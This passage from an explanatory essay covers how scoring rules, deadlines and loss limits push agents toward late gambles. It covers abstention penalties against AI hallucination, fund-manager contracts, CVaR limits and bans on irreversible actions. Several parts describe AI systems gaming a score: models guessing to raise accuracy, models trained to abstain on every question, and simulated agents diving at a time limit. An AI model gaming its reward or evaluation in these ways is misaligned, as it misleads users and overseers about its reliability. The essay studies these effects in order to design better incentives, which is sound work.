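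$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, set $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and penalty in the question given to the model.

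Their 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how the choice of score can determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a check in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

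| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. They would adopt it if the score included the stated penalty.

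Stating a penalty does not guarantee that a model will abstain often enough. The four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may respond to the prompt's wording and ignore the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, the threshold had little effect on whether they abstained.

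A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that the remedy has worked, and it can mean that models are withholding many correct answers. The models abstained on 91% of questions, but they were right 35% to 61% of the time when Moon told them to answer every question.

A separate program can apply the threshold to the model's estimated confidence. A higher threshold then never produces more answers, but this method depends on good estimates. In Moon's experiments, it beat the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% threshold when Moon had calibrated the estimates on the same questions, but did worse than the instruction at 75% when he had calibrated them on a different set.

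Developers can also build the penalty into training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, even for a user who needs 90%. Moon also cites a study in which models trained with the option to abstain could end up abstaining every time.

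Giving credit for "I don't know" removes the reward for guessing only if the average score is what counts. If the test has a pass mark, a model should still gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is one point short on the last question should answer even if it is only 40% confident, because "I don't know" means certain failure. A model exactly on the pass mark should say "I don't know" even if it is 95% confident.

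### Scoring a longer period or several dates

More time can give an agent that is behind a safe way to catch up. The agent in the earlier example needs 10 points and has a safe move that averages 4. With one move left, it should gamble. If the principal allows three moves, playing safe will bring in 12 points on average, so the agent is on course to finish ahead.

The incentive to gamble remains, though. About one time in seven, an agent that makes two safe moves has poor luck and still needs more than 5 points on the last move, so it should then gamble. If the principal also raises the target in proportion, to 30 points over three moves, the agent is as far behind per move as before and should gamble from the start.

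A longer period also weakens the effect of a loss limit. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that fewer extra rounds are needed when the safe action has a larger survival advantage. In the coin game, silver becomes the better first choice once the game lasts nine rounds.

Lengthening the game from three rounds to twelve lowers the player's chance of going bankrupt from 62.5% to 25%, though he should still switch to gambling on gold near the end.

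The scoring period has to be long enough for delayed harm to show up in the score. If that would take too long, the principal can instead estimate the value of the final state, as researchers did to stop simulated hoppers from diving at the time limit.

Three separate annual targets give an agent more deadlines than a single final one, but with less at stake each time. Overlapping periods are better because a failed gamble counts against the agent more than once. For fulcrum fees, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allows an adviser to measure performance over a rolling period and collect a fee at the end of each subperiod. If each year's fee depends on the last three years, a failed gamble lowers three fees in a row. But it may also leave the adviser far behind for the next two years, with a reason to gamble again if the fee has a floor.

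Longer evaluation periods help little if a short one remains. According to Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, the median fund manager has a three-year horizon, but well over 90% of contracts still tie a significant part of the bonus to a single year. The researchers also found risk shifting in the last six months of two-year windows. They were checking their method, not testing managers with two-year contracts, so this doesn't show whether longer contracts would help.

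Another option is to hide the end date or choose it at random, which makes a last-minute gamble harder to time.

### Limiting what the agent may do

A principal can also keep the scoring rule and restrict the agent's moves, most simply by capping its exposure. If the agent that needs 10 points is allowed only half of its usual gamble, the standard deviation of its result falls from 10 to 5. Its chance of success and its chance of losing 10 points or more both fall from 15.9% to 2.3%.

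A cap on each move is easy to get around when several moves remain, because four half-sized gambles with independent results have a combined standard deviation of 10, the same as one full-sized gamble. An agent that expects the cap to restrict it may also start gambling earlier. The cap should therefore cover the agent's total exposure up to the end. It need not reduce performance much if the agent rarely benefits from extreme risks. Watson's limits on its *Jeopardy!* bets, for example, barely lowered its chance of winning.

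A cap on standard deviation treats lucky and unlucky extremes alike, while *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures only the unlucky ones. At the 5% level, CVaR is the average result in the worst 5% of cases. The table shows it for four moves from the earlier one-move examples.

| Move | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 2 | −0.1 |
| Normally distributed gamble | 10 | −20.6 |
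| Long shot: gains 30 a tenth of the time, otherwise loses 3⅓ | 10 | −3.3 |
| Mirror image: gains 3⅓ nine times in ten, otherwise loses 30 | 10 | −30 |

Suppose the principal sets a CVaR limit that forbids any move whose worst 5% of results average below −10. An agent that needs 10 points can still take the long shot, which succeeds 10% of the time and never loses more than 3⅓ points. It cannot take the normally distributed gamble or the long shot's mirror image. Capping the standard deviation at 5 would rule out the long shot too. For a principal who can accept small losses but not large ones, a CVaR limit therefore gives up fewer wins than a cap on standard deviation.

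The calculation must use the full loss, including any part that the agent does not bear. With satisfaction at 10, the AI assistant would record a loss of 10 in the worst 5% of cases for both the moderate and the very detailed answer, while the user would lose 20 and 100 respectively. The limit also depends on knowing how often disasters happen. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent test runs will miss it.

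Some harmful actions involve no chance, so a limit on spread won't prevent them. The principal can instead ban irreversible actions, such as deleting records or signing a contract, shortly before the end, or require a person to approve them. The ban must start early enough that the harm from any action taken before it shows up in the final score. In the trap-jumping task, a jump just before the ban breaks even if the ban covers only the last step, but loses a point overall if it covers the last two.

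If irreversible actions are barred near the end, an agent with a target may gamble just before the bar takes effect. It then has to decide with less information, and may take a gamble that later events would have made unnecessary. The bar also blocks useful late actions, such as an urgent repair. Someone has to judge in advance which actions are irreversible, and the bar doesn't prevent harm that nobody foresaw.

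### When the late gamble is the right one

The owner of a trailing hockey team should want the coach to pull the goaltender, and paying the coach for goal difference would discourage this. The statistical agent that bets imaginary money against a deadline also needs no correction, because its bold bets do no harm if they fail.

In both cases, success is worth as much to the principal as the scoring rule implies, and the principal has accepted the possible consequences of failure. When owners gamble with borrowed money, their lenders may not have accepted those consequences. The gamble must also have a real chance of success, which a Go program's threat lacks if any competent opponent will answer it.

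Where a correction is needed, the remedies differ in the causes they can address.

| Remedy | Target | Limit on the agent's losses | Harm after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for points | Works if the gamble has a worse average | No help beyond the limit | No help |
| Penalise bad outcomes | Can work | No help beyond the limit | No help unless the penalty arrives before the end |
| Reward a safer outcome | Can work | Can work | Can work |
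| Symmetric pay | Works if it has no floor or ceiling | Works up to what the agent can pay | No help |
| Credit for abstaining | Stops guessing if the average score counts | No help | No help |
| Longer period | Reduces or moves the gamble | Reduces or moves the gamble | Works if the harm appears in time |
| Limits on moves | Works, but gives up some wins | Works if it counts the full loss | Works if someone has identified the harm |

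A principal can work through the following checks in order.

1. Decide what a narrow failure, a heavy failure and an extra point of success are each worth. If the scoring rule already matches those values, and nobody else bears the losses, leave it alone.
2. Look for harm that appears after scoring ends. If there is any, extend the scoring period, estimate the value of the final state or restrict the actions that cause it.
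3. Compare the largest possible loss with the most the agent can lose. If the possible loss is larger, don't rely on penalties.
4. If the cause is a target, set the payment for points at what they are really worth. If some losses are unacceptable at any price, add a limit on the worst outcomes.
5. Test the agent again under the new rule, both above and below the target and with little time left. Include positions near any new deadline, floor or cap, because the gamble may have moved there.
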